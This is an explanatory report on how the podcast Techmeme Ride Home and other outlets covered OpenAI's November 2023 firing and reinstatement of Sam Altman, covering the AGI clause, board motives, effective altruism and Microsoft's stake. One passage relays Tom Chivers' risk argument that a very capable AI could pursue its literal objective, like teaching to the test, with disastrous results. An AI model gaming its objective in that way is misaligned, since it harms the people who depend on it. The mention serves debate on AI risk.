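# How Techmeme Ride Home covered the OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

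## The podcast, OpenAI's board and the week before the firing

On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Twelve days later, Altman was formally back in the job, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board. Techmeme Ride Home, a daily technology news podcast hosted by Brian McCullough, covered the crisis in episodes of about 15 minutes. It had also covered OpenAI's board three days before the firing, in an item about who would decide when the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most valuable intellectual work at least as well as people.

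### How the show works

The show took its name from Techmeme, a website that gathers and ranks the day's technology headlines from other outlets. Its back catalogue now appears under the name Tech Brew Ride Home, and the listing for one 2023 episode, *Tue. 11/14*, gives the newsletter company Morning Brew as the publisher. According to the catalogue, the weekday episodes of November 2023 ran between 15 and 19 minutes, including adverts.

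McCullough spent much of that time reading aloud. He introduces a story in a few sentences, says "quoting" and the name of the outlet, reads a long passage and closes with "end quote". He adds short comments between passages and sometimes in the middle of one. On 20 November most of the OpenAI segment came from a single article in The Atlantic. The next day he read from The Verge and The Information, then read an entire X thread by Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare. McCullough did no reporting of his own in either episode, so he contributed only the choice of articles and the short comments.

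Transcripts have turned up for only those two episodes, Techmeme Ride Home (2023) for 20 November and Techmeme Ride Home's *Tue. 11/21* (2023) for the day after. Both are machine-generated and garble names (OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, becomes "Billy Suskevar"), but they are otherwise easy to follow. For the other episodes, the evidence is the published show notes, which contain a summary and a list of source articles. They show what McCullough covered but not everything he said about it.

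McCullough also invested in start-ups through the Ride Home Fund and the Ride Home AI Fund. The show notes for 15 November included sign-up links for people who wanted to invest alongside both funds. The podcast feed also carried interviews with companies the funds had backed, under the label "Portfolio Profile". The first for the AI fund, with Automated Data, came out on 13 November. An interview with Freeplay followed on 19 November, two days after the firing, and one with SF Compute on 22 November. McCullough told listeners on 21 November that SF Compute had Nvidia chips for them to use and that it was one of the AI fund's companies. Neither the show notes nor the two transcripts mention a stake in OpenAI or Microsoft, and the investments alone are not evidence that the coverage was slanted.

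### A charity in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and raised $130.5 million from donors. By 2019 its leaders had concluded that donations would never pay for the computing power they wanted, so they set up a for-profit subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. When OpenAI announced the change, it said the nonprofit's board would control the subsidiary. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the subsidiary's obligation to OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, came before their financial stake.

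Microsoft accepted those terms. It invested about $13 billion through early 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). In exchange it got a minority economic interest and licences to OpenAI's technology, but no seat on the board.

Altman had presented this arrangement to the US Senate in May 2023 as a set of safeguards. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter in which lawyers, academics and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring, quotes his testimony. Altman told the senators that the nonprofit fully controlled the subsidiary, that each director had a legal duty to further the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI, and that the principal beneficiary was humanity rather than OpenAI's investors. Six months later, the same control allowed a handful of directors to remove Altman without consulting Microsoft,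 which had supplied most of OpenAI's funding.

OpenAI's board had six directors in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who was OpenAI's president and the board's chairman. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

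The crisis itself went as follows.

- 17 November: Late in the afternoon the board announces Altman's dismissal, on the ground that he was not "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Microsoft reportedly learns of it one minute earlier. Brockman loses the chair and resigns from the company within hours.
- 18 November: Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, tells staff in a memo that the cause was a "breakdown in communications" and not malfeasance; *Archive for November 17, 2023* (2023), a blog's collection of reports from those days, reproduces the Axios story on it. Talks begin about bringing Altman back.
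- 19 November: The talks break down. The board names Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
- 20 November: Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announces in the early hours that Altman and Brockman will join Microsoft. More than 500 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees sign a letter saying that they may leave unless the board resigns and reinstates Altman. Sutskever signs it too.
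- 21 November: Altman is still negotiating. Late that night, San Francisco time, OpenAI announces an agreement in principle for his return under a new board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo.
- 29 November: Altman formally resumes the job, and OpenAI announces that Microsoft will have a board observer, who may attend meetings but has no vote.

### 13 and 14 November: Microsoft's money and the AGI clause

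McCullough led the episode of Monday 13 November, "Can OpenAI Outrun Everybody?", with OpenAI's finances. He drew on a Financial Times interview in which Altman looked for more money from Microsoft. Altman spoke warmly of the partnership and said OpenAI would be seeking much more funding, because there was "a lot of compute to build out between here and AGI".

The next day's episode, Techmeme Ride Home's *Tue. 11/14*, led with what Google pays Apple to be the iPhone's search engine. Its summary ended with an item on OpenAI's independent board, which "gets to decide when AGI has been achieved (and maybe x's Microsoft out)". Listeners who had heard on Monday that OpenAI wanted more of Microsoft's money to build AGI now heard that Microsoft might have no claim on AGI once it existed. The show notes do not connect the two items, and it is unknown whether McCullough did so on air.

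The Tuesday item drew on an article by Sharon Goldman in VentureBeat, which Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI’s board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023) reposts almost verbatim. The story began when Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued on a panel that people should trust OpenAI more than Meta because a nonprofit owned it. Logan Kilpatrick, who handled OpenAI's relations with developers, responded on X by quoting the company's web page about its structure, which contained the rule about AGI. Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’*, which picked up the VentureBeat story, dates the text to the previous June.

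OpenAI has since rewritten the page, and OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer contains the rule, but Goldman (2024) quoted the old wording again in a later article for Fortune. The AGI clause, which the programmer Simon Willison considers dead since the two companies agreed new terms in 2026, worked like this in 2023:

1. OpenAI defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The same definition stood in its 2019 contract with Microsoft, which became public as a trial exhibit in 2026, according to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).
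2. The nonprofit's board decided when a system met the definition. The published rule had no test or outside referee, and it gave Microsoft no say.
3. A system that the board had judged to be AGI was then "excluded from IP licenses and other commercial terms with Microsoft".
4. Those licences and terms applied only to "pre-AGI technology". Control of the AGI itself stayed with the nonprofit.

Under this wording, Microsoft would have lost any right to the new system but kept its rights to the older models. Some later summaries go further. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* says the existing licences would also end once the board declared AGI, and Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes a declaration as the end of Microsoft's access. The published sentence fits the narrower reading better, though the contract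 behind it was still secret in 2023. The commercial difference might have been small, since few customers would pay for older models if an AGI were on sale elsewhere.

The line about crossing Microsoft out was therefore a fair summary, and the "maybe" was justified. Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that it was unusual for a board to decide something so specific but that he saw no legal obstacle. He foresaw trouble with Microsoft, a minority investor whose interest in profit could conflict directly with the controlling nonprofit's mission. He thought a "big dispute" was possible if OpenAI was sincere about that mission, and he doubted that Microsoft would have negotiated away every duty owed to it.

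"Independent" was a looser description, since half of the six directors were OpenAI employees, including the chief executive. OpenAI said that most of its board was independent, but Suzy Fulton, another lawyer whom VentureBeat interviewed, explained the safeguard as a majority of members without equity in the company. With three employees on the board, a majority could be independent only by a test of that kind. A listener who pictured six outsiders overseeing Altman would have been surprised to hear three days later that the chief scientist had helped to remove him.

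The VentureBeat article that McCullough used, published before the firing was announced, also covered a subject missing from the show notes. Goldman wrote that D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the most effective ways to do good. Part of the movement gives priority to the risks of advanced AI. An OpenAI spokesperson denied that any director was an effective altruist and said the outside directors dealt with the movement only on AI safety or to offer an outsider's perspective. Gizmodo's reporter was unconvinced, pointing to a post Toner had written for an effective altruism website in 2020 and to McCauley's seat on the board of Effective Ventures, which funds the Centre for Effective Altruism.

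### What McCullough remembered six days later

On 20 November, McCullough reminded listeners that he had briefly discussed the board on a recent episode. He recalled having hinted that the directors could "shut down OpenAI's for-profit operations" once they judged that the company had reached AGI.

The published documents do not support that. Under the AGI clause, a finding that OpenAI had reached AGI would have removed one system from Microsoft's deal, but the subsidiary could have stayed open and kept selling its older models. The 2019 announcement and Altman's Senate testimony, as quoted in Not for Private Gain, do not describe an automatic shutdown either.

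Two real provisions come close to what McCullough described. One is the OpenAI Charter's promise that if another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". That would have drastically changed the business, but the trigger was someone else's success. The other is the board's general control. The directors had to put the mission before profit, and they could presumably have curtailed or even closed the commercial side if they believed the mission required it. They would not have needed to declare AGI to do so, and they also relied on this general control when they dismissed Altman.

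McCullough was right that the board had great power over the business but wrong about what would lead the board to use it. Anyone who heard that the directors could shut the company down if it reached AGI, and then that they had suddenly fired its chief executive, might well have wondered whether they thought AGI had arrived, though the board announced nothing of the kind.

It is unclear when the mistake began. The show notes for 14 November correctly give Microsoft as the party that loses out, so McCullough may have misremembered, or he may have put it loosely the first time as well. Later in the same episode, he interrupted his reading of the Atlantic article to say that this was "the board" he "hadn't known existed before" the previous week. But the sentence he had just read was about the superalignment team, an OpenAI research group that worked on controlling AI more capable than people.

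### The rest of the week

After Tuesday, OpenAI and Microsoft stayed in the news for their products. On 15 November McCullough reported that OpenAI was pausing new ChatGPT Plus subscriptions because demand was too high. On 16 November he led with Microsoft's Ignite conference, where the company presented the first AI chips it had designed itself.

The show notes for Friday 17 November list no OpenAI story. The episode led with Apple's decision to adopt RCS, a messaging standard that Google had promoted, then covered IBM's withdrawal of its advertising from X and Amazon's plan to sell new cars. The board announced the firing late that afternoon, after it could be included in the day's show. Listeners wrote to McCullough asking for an emergency episode, but over the weekend the feed carried only the interview with Freeplay and a recording of his guest appearance on another podcast, about AI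 and regulatory capture. He first discussed the firing on Monday.

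## 20 November: the firing explained as a dispute over safety and speed

McCullough began Monday's episode by saying there was "really only one story" that day, and everything before the first advertising break was about OpenAI. The head of Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car company, had resigned the night before, which McCullough said would have led the show on a normal day.

### Why he was glad to have waited

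McCullough said he was glad he had not tried to make the emergency episode that listeners wanted, because the board's first statement had been misleading. The complaint about Altman's candour had sounded to him as though the board had caught Altman doing something bad, "either in a business sense or a personal sense", and bad enough to explain such a sudden firing. A show recorded on Friday night would probably have been full of guesses about what Altman had done. Within hours, McCullough said, it became clear that this was "something of a boardroom coup" rather than a new scandal.

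Waiting was sensible, but "instead" goes too far. The directors who fired Altman still said they had acted because he was not open with them. *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), a New York Times report reprinted in Deccan Herald, quotes a memo to staff that all four signed on Sunday night. The memo said Altman's behaviour and lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". McCullough read out a few words of it, including "lack of transparency", but left out the part about supervision, which was the directors' main argument. A board has to be able to rely on what its chief executive tells it to do its job, whatever its members think about the dangers of AI.

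### The weekend in his telling

McCullough recounted the weekend's events, from Brockman's resignation to Nadella's announcement that Altman and Brockman were joining Microsoft. He said word had spread almost at once that Altman was talking to investors about a new company. By his account, the board said it stood by its decision and then, "perhaps with Microsoft's assistance", begged Altman to return. He could not imagine what the directors had promised Altman.

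McCullough got two details wrong. The directors sent their memo after the talks had failed, and his order, which has them swinging from defiance to begging, makes them look more erratic than they were. He also said that Nadella posted the news at 3am "his time". The business analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *OpenAI’s Misalignment and Microsoft’s Gain*, puts the post at 11:53pm Pacific time, which is about 3am on the East Coast.

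McCullough said that Sutskever "seems to have been the driving force" and that this became clear when Brockman resigned. Brockman's resignation showed which side he was on, but not who had led the other side. Still, Thompson also wrote that Sutskever had led the board, and later reporting gives the idea some support. According to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, Sutskever had told three directors before the firing that Altman should not have "the finger on the button for AGI".

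The staff letter, with its first 500 or so signatures, appeared while McCullough was writing the segment. He warned that OpenAI might not be a going concern by the time people heard the episode. The next day he read out a report in The Verge that nearly the whole company had signed.

### What The Atlantic reported

McCullough did not expect anyone to know what had really happened "for quite a while". But from everything he had read and heard over the weekend, he thought The Atlantic's "Inside the Chaos at OpenAI", by Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel, "sounds closest to what might actually be true". He did not name the writers.

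He gave no other reason for choosing it, but other technology writers thought highly of it too. Willison (2023) called it "outstanding reporting" and said it strongly supported the theory that the firing came from a disagreement over commercial speed and safety. Timothy B. Lee recommended it in Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, and Thompson quoted two paragraphs of it. Hendrix (2023), who interviewed Hao on 22 November, said in *The Saga at OpenAI* that the article drew on interviews with ten current and former employees.

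The part McCullough read starts in 2022, when OpenAI heard rumours that its rival Anthropic was developing a chatbot. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, reportedly because they thought OpenAI released products too fast. That November, OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch a chatbot of their own within weeks. The quickest way was to put a chat window on an existing model, GPT-3.5, and the leaders called the result a "low-key research preview". Altman and other executives argued that seeing how people used it would help OpenAI develop GPT-4.

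ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so quietly that many employees did not notice, including some who worked on safety. Helen Toner later said that the directors had learned about it on Twitter, according to *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024). Some employees who knew about the release bet on how many people would use it in the first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

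That success put the company under great strain, and more new products added to the strain. The launch of GPT-4 then frustrated the alignment team, which worked on making models follow instructions and on stopping them from producing abuse or confident falsehoods. Many on the team thought OpenAI had launched GPT-4 too quickly, without enough safety work. A growing number of them feared existential risk, the danger that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent disaster.

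Sutskever's views were shifting in the same direction. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who had supervised his doctorate, told The Atlantic that rapid progress had made Sutskever more confident that AGI would arrive soon, and so more concerned with preventing its dangers. Three employees said that Sutskever had begun to behave "like a spiritual leader". He led staff at a holiday party in chanting "Feel the AGI!" At a meeting of the company's leaders, he burned a wooden effigy representing an AI whose goals differ from people's. In July 2023, OpenAI made him co-leader of its new superalignment team.

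Meanwhile, OpenAI had started work on GPT-5, and Altman was reportedly trying to raise billions of dollars for a company that would make AI chips. The article also reported that he had told employees the models were still at an early stage and that OpenAI should earn enough to spend "without limits on alignment and safety concerns". ChatGPT was reportedly on course to bring in more than $1 billion a year.

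The passages McCullough read are good evidence that OpenAI's staff were divided, but much weaker evidence of why the board acted. They describe no board decision before Altman's firing, and their only remark about the directors' views is that people fearful of AI also make up "a portion of OpenAI's current board". That gives some directors a possible motive, but it does not show what they discussed or what persuaded four of them to vote together.

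McCullough also shortened the article without telling listeners. The passages he cut reported that OpenAI had moved some of its already small trust-and-safety staff off work on other kinds of abuse, and that some employees had mental-health problems under the strain. OpenAI also took computing power from research groups to keep up with demand for ChatGPT, as Lee noted in his summary. These were some of the most concrete complaints in the article, and without them the chant and the burning effigy stood out even more.

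### Which words were McCullough's

McCullough added the phrases "boardroom coup" and "driving force" himself, along with the suggestion that a recent "demo day" had been "the match that started the explosion". He presumably meant OpenAI's developer conference earlier that month, which the passages he read do not mention. Lee also suspected that the event had done nothing to calm the board, but neither of them had evidence that it set off the firing.

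The harshest remark in the segment came from The Atlantic, which described the faction's beliefs as "at times seemingly rooted in the realm of science fiction". A listener could easily have mistaken this for McCullough's own words, because the transcript has no "end quote" here and the article runs straight into an advert for a betting company.

McCullough's one interruption was more confusing, because he seemed to take the superalignment team for the board. The team had no power over the chief executive. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), it did not even get the resources OpenAI had publicly promised it. McCullough had described the nonprofit's board correctly a few minutes earlier, so this was probably a slip. Sutskever belonged to both groups, which may be why McCullough mixed them up. But anyone who took him literally would have thought that a safety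 team created in July had fired Altman, and would hardly have doubted that it did so over safety.

The transcript has errors of its own. It dates the holiday party to 2020, but *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) quotes the same sentence from The Atlantic with the year 2022. That year is almost certainly right, because Hendrix also placed the party in the previous year. Either McCullough or the software could have made the mistake. The transcript also has Sutskever regretting his "partition in the board's actions", which should read "participation". The betting pool and its figures match the extract that Willison published the same day.

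### The denial he left out

McCullough mentioned Shear's appointment but left out a statement by Shear that contradicted the safety explanation. Shear (2023) announced the appointment on X at about 4am Eastern time on Monday, before McCullough recorded. In a postscript, Shear said he had checked the board's reasoning before taking the job. He wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

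The denial covers only a "specific" disagreement. The directors could have fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them about safety and other matters, without disagreeing over any particular product. Shear had also only just arrived and was passing on what the board had told him. Still, he had spoken to the directors, and The Atlantic's account did not quote them, so his postscript was worth mentioning in the episode.

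Thompson was more careful that morning. He quoted The Atlantic on the "power struggle" between OpenAI's "two ideological extremes", but said the board might well have had cause. He cited another newsletter writer, Eric Newcomer, whose sources said some directors felt they could not oversee the company because they could not believe Altman. Thompson opposed the people he called "AI doomers", and said he was "wary of a narrative that confirms my priors".

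Hao became more cautious too. When Hendrix asked two days later whether the reason for the firing was still unknown, she replied, "We have no idea, absolutely no idea." She still thought the success of ChatGPT had driven the two factions apart, but she could not say whether Sutskever had been "a central player or just the messenger". McCullough's "might actually be true" therefore expressed about the right level of confidence, though he followed it with several minutes of vivid detail that all supported the same explanation.

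### Effective altruism in the press

Other commentators blamed effective altruism for the same events, sometimes citing the same article. Roberts quoted The Atlantic on the chant and the effigy in Fortune's cryptocurrency newsletter on the morning of 20 November. He compared OpenAI with FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had supported the movement and was awaiting sentencing for fraud. Roberts named McCauley and Toner as the directors with ties to the movement and was unsure about Sutskever. He conceded that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, but expected it to be less popular afterwards.

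Lee's article of the same day described the connections in more detail. Open Philanthropy, a foundation devoted to effective altruism, gave OpenAI at least $30 million in its early years, and one of the foundation's executives, Holden Karnofsky, sat on the board. When Karnofsky resigned, Toner, who had once worked for the foundation, took his seat. Her employer, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy. In 2022 the foundation also gave more than $11 million to Effective Ventures, a charity that had McCauley on its board. Lee saw nothing improper in these connections. He assumed that all four directors had believed they were protecting humanity from a future superhuman AI.

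Vinod Khosla was angrier in an opinion piece that The Information ran shortly after the weekend. He wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have delayed the benefits of AI. He criticized the directors as a group, though he also mocked Toner's job title without naming her. The article disclosed that Khosla's firm had invested in OpenAI, so he had money at stake in Altman's return.

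By 22 November the explanation had appeared in the Wall Street Journal. In *How a Fervent Belief Split Silicon Valley*, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) reported that the movement had helped to cause the "blowup at OpenAI". Thompson's article of 20 November does not mention the movement.

Semafor made the broadest claim about the board. It said that three of the six directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, had "deep ties" to effective altruism and that Sutskever was generally sympathetic to its views on AI. Lovely replied the next day in *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, which accepted the point about Toner and McCauley and rejected OpenAI's earlier denial that any director was an effective altruist. But the claim about D'Angelo rested mainly on his links with Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds Open Philanthropy. The two had worked together at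 Facebook, and D'Angelo sat on the board of Moskovitz's company Asana. None of the long-standing effective altruists Lovely asked thought D'Angelo was one. On the movement's main online forum, Toner's name appeared 87 times, McCauley's 24 times and D'Angelo's not at all.

The vote also counts against blaming the firing mainly on effective altruism. Four of the six directors removed Altman, and only two of them, Toner and McCauley, had documented ties to the movement. They needed the votes of both Sutskever and D'Angelo, each of whom had co-founded a company worth billions and was still helping to run it. The movement may well have shaped how Toner and McCauley thought about their duties, but it cannot explain why the other two agreed with them. On this evidence, Lovely was right to call it "a stretch" to put most of the blame on effective altruism.

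### What listeners heard instead

The phrase "effective altruism" does not appear in the Techmeme Ride Home transcripts for 20 and 21 November. McCullough had probably come across the subject, because the VentureBeat article he used for his 14 November item discussed the outside directors' ties to the movement. It is not known why he left it out.

The omission spared his listeners a weak argument and the comparison with FTX. They heard about a conflict inside a company in which each side had reasons for what it wanted, but not that two of the outside directors had links to an organised movement with its own money and ideas. Those links are relevant to understanding the board, even if they do not explain the vote. The passages he read made the fear of existential risk seem to have developed inside OpenAI, around Sutskever.

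Listeners also heard very little about why anyone held that fear. Tom Chivers supplied the argument two days later in Semafor's *What we’ve learned about the robot apocalypse from the OpenAI debacle* (2023). The worry is that a very capable system will do exactly what people tell it, much as teachers teach to the test when their school is judged on grades. If the system were far more powerful than a human mind, the results could be disastrous. Chivers thought the affair had made people who worry about this easy to mock, but he denied that the idea was "crazy sci-fi". Hinton and OpenAI's founders had all called it plausible. Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist at Meta, disagreed. The Atlantic passage quoted Hinton only on Sutskever's state of mind, so McCullough's listeners did not hear that Hinton took the danger seriously too.

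McCullough also named only one of the four directors who fired Altman, though he ended the episode by asking listeners to recommend it as "the best 10-minute summary" of the weekend. The one he named was Sutskever, who had already apologised and signed the letter against the board. He did not name the three who were still holding out, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, until Tuesday.

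## 21 November: the board's motives and Microsoft's position

On Tuesday McCullough tried to work out for himself what the board wanted, after relying on The Atlantic to explain the firing the day before. He then turned to how the crisis had affected Microsoft. The episode, "The Sam Altman Thing Is Nowhere Near Resolved", was his last live show before Thanksgiving, so listeners got no more news from him until 27 November.

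### Altman's unfinished move

McCullough opened with The Verge's *Sam Altman is still trying to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023), which reported that Altman and Brockman would return to OpenAI if the directors who had fired Altman resigned. Sources called Microsoft's hiring announcement a "holding pattern", made because the company needed some resolution before the stock market opened on Monday. Sutskever, one of the four remaining directors, now wanted Altman back, so Altman needed only two of the other three to change their minds.

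Shear, the board's choice of chief executive, was in a weak position. Employees had refused to attend a meeting with him on Sunday and had responded to his appointment with a rude emoji on Slack. According to The Verge, he had been unable to get the board's detailed reasons for the firing in writing, and OpenAI's investors had not seen them either. He planned to hire an independent investigator to find out what had happened. In his post on X, he gave himself 30 days to get a full report and said he would push for "significant governance changes" if necessary.

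### McCullough's argument about the board

McCullough's biggest question, apart from how the story would end, was "what's up with the board". He assumed "in good faith" that the directors were taking a stand on principle, "something about slowing the development of AI perhaps", but found it "hard to see how blowing up OpenAI achieves their ends". He reasoned that if they held out, most of the staff would regroup elsewhere, perhaps at Microsoft, and asked what options the directors had left. If they also objected to a giant like Microsoft "calling the shots on AI development", he thought they were too late, because their leverage through the nonprofit seemed to have "evaporated".

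He had good reason for what he said about the staff, since nearly all of them had signed the letter and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Microsoft also had access to much of the technology. Thompson pointed out in Stratechery that it already had a perpetual licence to everything OpenAI had made short of AGI, including the source code and the model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Kevin Roose added in a New York Times column, *The winners and losers of OpenAI’s wild weekend*, that Altman's new laboratory would be free of the nonprofit's control and might move even faster.

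The AGI clause would not have helped the board either, because it covered only systems that OpenAI built. An earlier agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own with OpenAI's technology, but Thompson understood that the latest agreement had dropped the ban. If it had hired OpenAI's researchers, Microsoft could have tried to build an AGI that no nonprofit board controlled.

Later in the same episode, McCullough read out a thread by Matthew Prince, who expected Microsoft's bureaucracy to wear down OpenAI's researchers until nearly all the senior ones left. McCullough did not connect this to the earlier argument, but if Prince was right, breaking up OpenAI would have slowed its work after all. That would still have been a poor result for directors who wanted AGI built safely, because it would have come later but from people they did not control.

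According to Fortune (2023), an OpenAI lawyer told Helen Toner in the days after the firing that the decision might cause the company to collapse and that she would breach her legal duties unless she resigned at once. Toner replied that the company's collapse would be "consistent with the mission".

This was a defensible statement of the directors' duties. Thompson quoted a warning in the subsidiary's operating agreement that the company "may never make a profit". Under OpenAI's Charter, its "primary fiduciary duty" was to humanity, as Jones (2023) noted in *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes*. The Charter also said that OpenAI would fulfil its mission if its work helped others to build safe AGI. Directors who sincerely believed that humanity would be better off without the company could therefore let it fail.

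But McCullough was asking whether closing OpenAI would achieve anything, and Toner's remark does not settle that. If the staff moved to Microsoft, the same people would continue the same work for a company with no comparable duty to humanity. Thompson had made this objection on Monday, writing that an organisation committed to safe AI had "basically handed off all of its work" to a giant for-profit company. The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"* reports that Toner later described her remark as a response to "intimidation tactics" and said the directors had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, not to bring about its collapse.

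McCullough dismissed the board's leverage too quickly. Thompson agreed with him that the directors had none, because they depended on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Microsoft had not yet paid out much of what it had promised. But the directors still legally controlled OpenAI, and Altman's supporters were trying to persuade them to resign because nobody could simply remove them. Although the directors could not run OpenAI without its staff, Altman needed the directors' agreement to get his job back. They agreed that night, and in return D'Angelo kept his seat and Altman came back facing an internal investigation, as Meyer (2023) reported in *The OpenAI outcome is pretty ideal for Microsoft*.

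Like McCullough, Roose assumed that the board had wanted to slow AI down, but he reached the opposite verdict. He thought the directors had "clearly succeeded" on their own terms, because they had worried that Altman was moving too fast and had stopped him. McCullough's reasoning was better because it considered what Altman and the staff would do next, but both verdicts depended on the same assumption about the board's motive.

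### Two denials

Besides the Atlantic article, Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* offers some evidence for that assumption. It reports that Sutskever suggested at a staff meeting that OpenAI had needed to remove Altman to build AGI "that benefits all of humanity". Some employees took this to mean the company had been moving too fast.

Two people who had spoken to the board said otherwise. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, wrote in a staff memo of 18 November that after "multiple conversations with the board", managers could say "definitively" that the directors had not acted because of "malfeasance" or anything in the company's financial, business, safety, security or privacy practices. Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* (2023) includes the full memo. Shear, in a postscript two days later, denied "any specific disagreement on safety".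 Tuesday's transcript includes neither statement, although McCullough read out Shear's plan for an investigation.

Lightcap's denial covers more subjects than Shear's, but it also has a gap. Because it refers to the company's "practices", it rules out a discovery that OpenAI had broken its own safety rules more clearly than it rules out a disagreement over how fast to move. Lightcap was also trying to calm frightened employees, and he had not taken part in the decision.

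Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* (2023) noted that Shear had publicly supported a "slowdown" of work on advanced AI, so he might have been expected to sympathise with the board if it had acted out of caution. But he also needed to keep OpenAI's customers and staff, and The Verge's report suggests that the directors had explained their reasons to him only orally.

The statements would still have improved McCullough's analysis, because they pointed to a simpler explanation. Perhaps the directors replaced Altman because they no longer trusted him, and did not foresee that almost the entire staff would threaten to follow him out. In that case they had no hidden strategy and never meant to destroy OpenAI. Toner later gave much the same account in a post that Fortune quotes. She wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated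 by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She was defending her own conduct, but her version agrees with what Lightcap and Shear had said before anyone knew how the crisis would end.

### The approach to Anthropic

McCullough thought the board's approaches to other executives suggested that the directors "had some sort of a plan". Before Shear accepted the interim job, the board had reportedly offered it to Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub, and to Alex Wang, the chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI. It had also approached Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, about replacing Altman and possibly merging Anthropic with OpenAI.

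He was reading from a story in The Information by Stephanie Palazzolo, who cited one person with direct knowledge. The board had raised a merger as part of its attempt to recruit Amodei, who quickly turned down the job because of his position at Anthropic. Palazzolo could not establish whether the two sides had seriously discussed a merger. An agency report published by TechCentral the next day, *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023), cited two people briefed on the matter who said Amodei had declined both the job and the merger. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Sutskever gave a fuller account of the talks in a deposition two years later, including Anthropic's initial "excitement".

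The board plausibly had a purpose in choosing Amodei. He was one of the former OpenAI employees who had founded Anthropic, and The Information described him as an outspoken advocate of caution. A merger under him would also have addressed part of McCullough's objection, because OpenAI's models and any staff who stayed would have been overseen by people who shared the directors' concerns, assuming the directors had those concerns. A merger would also have resembled the Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and start helping it.

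The story is much weaker as evidence of a plan made before the firing. The board approached Amodei only after it had dismissed Altman. The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger* lists Amodei as the first person approached, followed by Friedman and Wang, then Shear. Three refusals in one weekend look more like a hurried search than a prior plan. The story also described how messy a merger would have been, because Microsoft was OpenAI's investor and exclusive cloud provider, while Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic and had multibillion-dollar cloud contracts with it.

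### What Nadella wanted

After the Verge article came out, Nadella gave television interviews, and McCullough read The Verge's additions to its story. Nadella told CNBC that whether Altman and the staff came to Microsoft was up to OpenAI's board, management and employees, and that he was "open to both options". On a board seat for Microsoft, he said only that something in OpenAI's governance had to change. According to CNBC's own report, which NBC New York (2023) carried, it became less clear as Monday went on that Altman and Brockman would join Microsoft.

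Nadella was blunter with Bloomberg the same day. "Surprises are bad," he said in the interview that Jones reported, and he promised to make sure that some of the necessary changes happened. *In the battle to bring ousted founder Sam Altman back to OpenAI* (Kahn, 2023) reported that some people had blamed Nadella for letting Microsoft become so dependent on OpenAI without securing a board seat. During the weekend's negotiations, The Information reported that Microsoft was considering either a seat or the observer role it eventually took.

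### Prince's comparison of three days

McCullough said he had been "fascinated" by a thread from Prince, the head of Cloudflare, and read all of it. Prince called his view contrarian and named "Kevin Rose" as an example of someone with the opposite opinion. The name in the transcript is probably a mistake for Roose, whose column had declared Microsoft a winner. Prince compared Microsoft's position at three moments.

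- **Friday morning, before the firing:** Microsoft had invested about $11 billion and "captured most of its upside", but it was far enough from OpenAI that embarrassing mistakes by ChatGPT were OpenAI's problem. Brad Smith could also use OpenAI's separate status in arguments with regulators.
- **Sunday morning:** This was the lowest point. Microsoft risked losing the whole $11 billion and looking foolish for having invested so much without any real control. Fund managers who held Microsoft shares were asking Prince how that was even possible.
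- **When he wrote, after Nadella's offer to Altman:** Microsoft was better off than on Sunday but "far, far worse off" than on Friday. It would probably hire many of OpenAI's people, which would add little to what it already had, and it would now have to answer for their models' mistakes.

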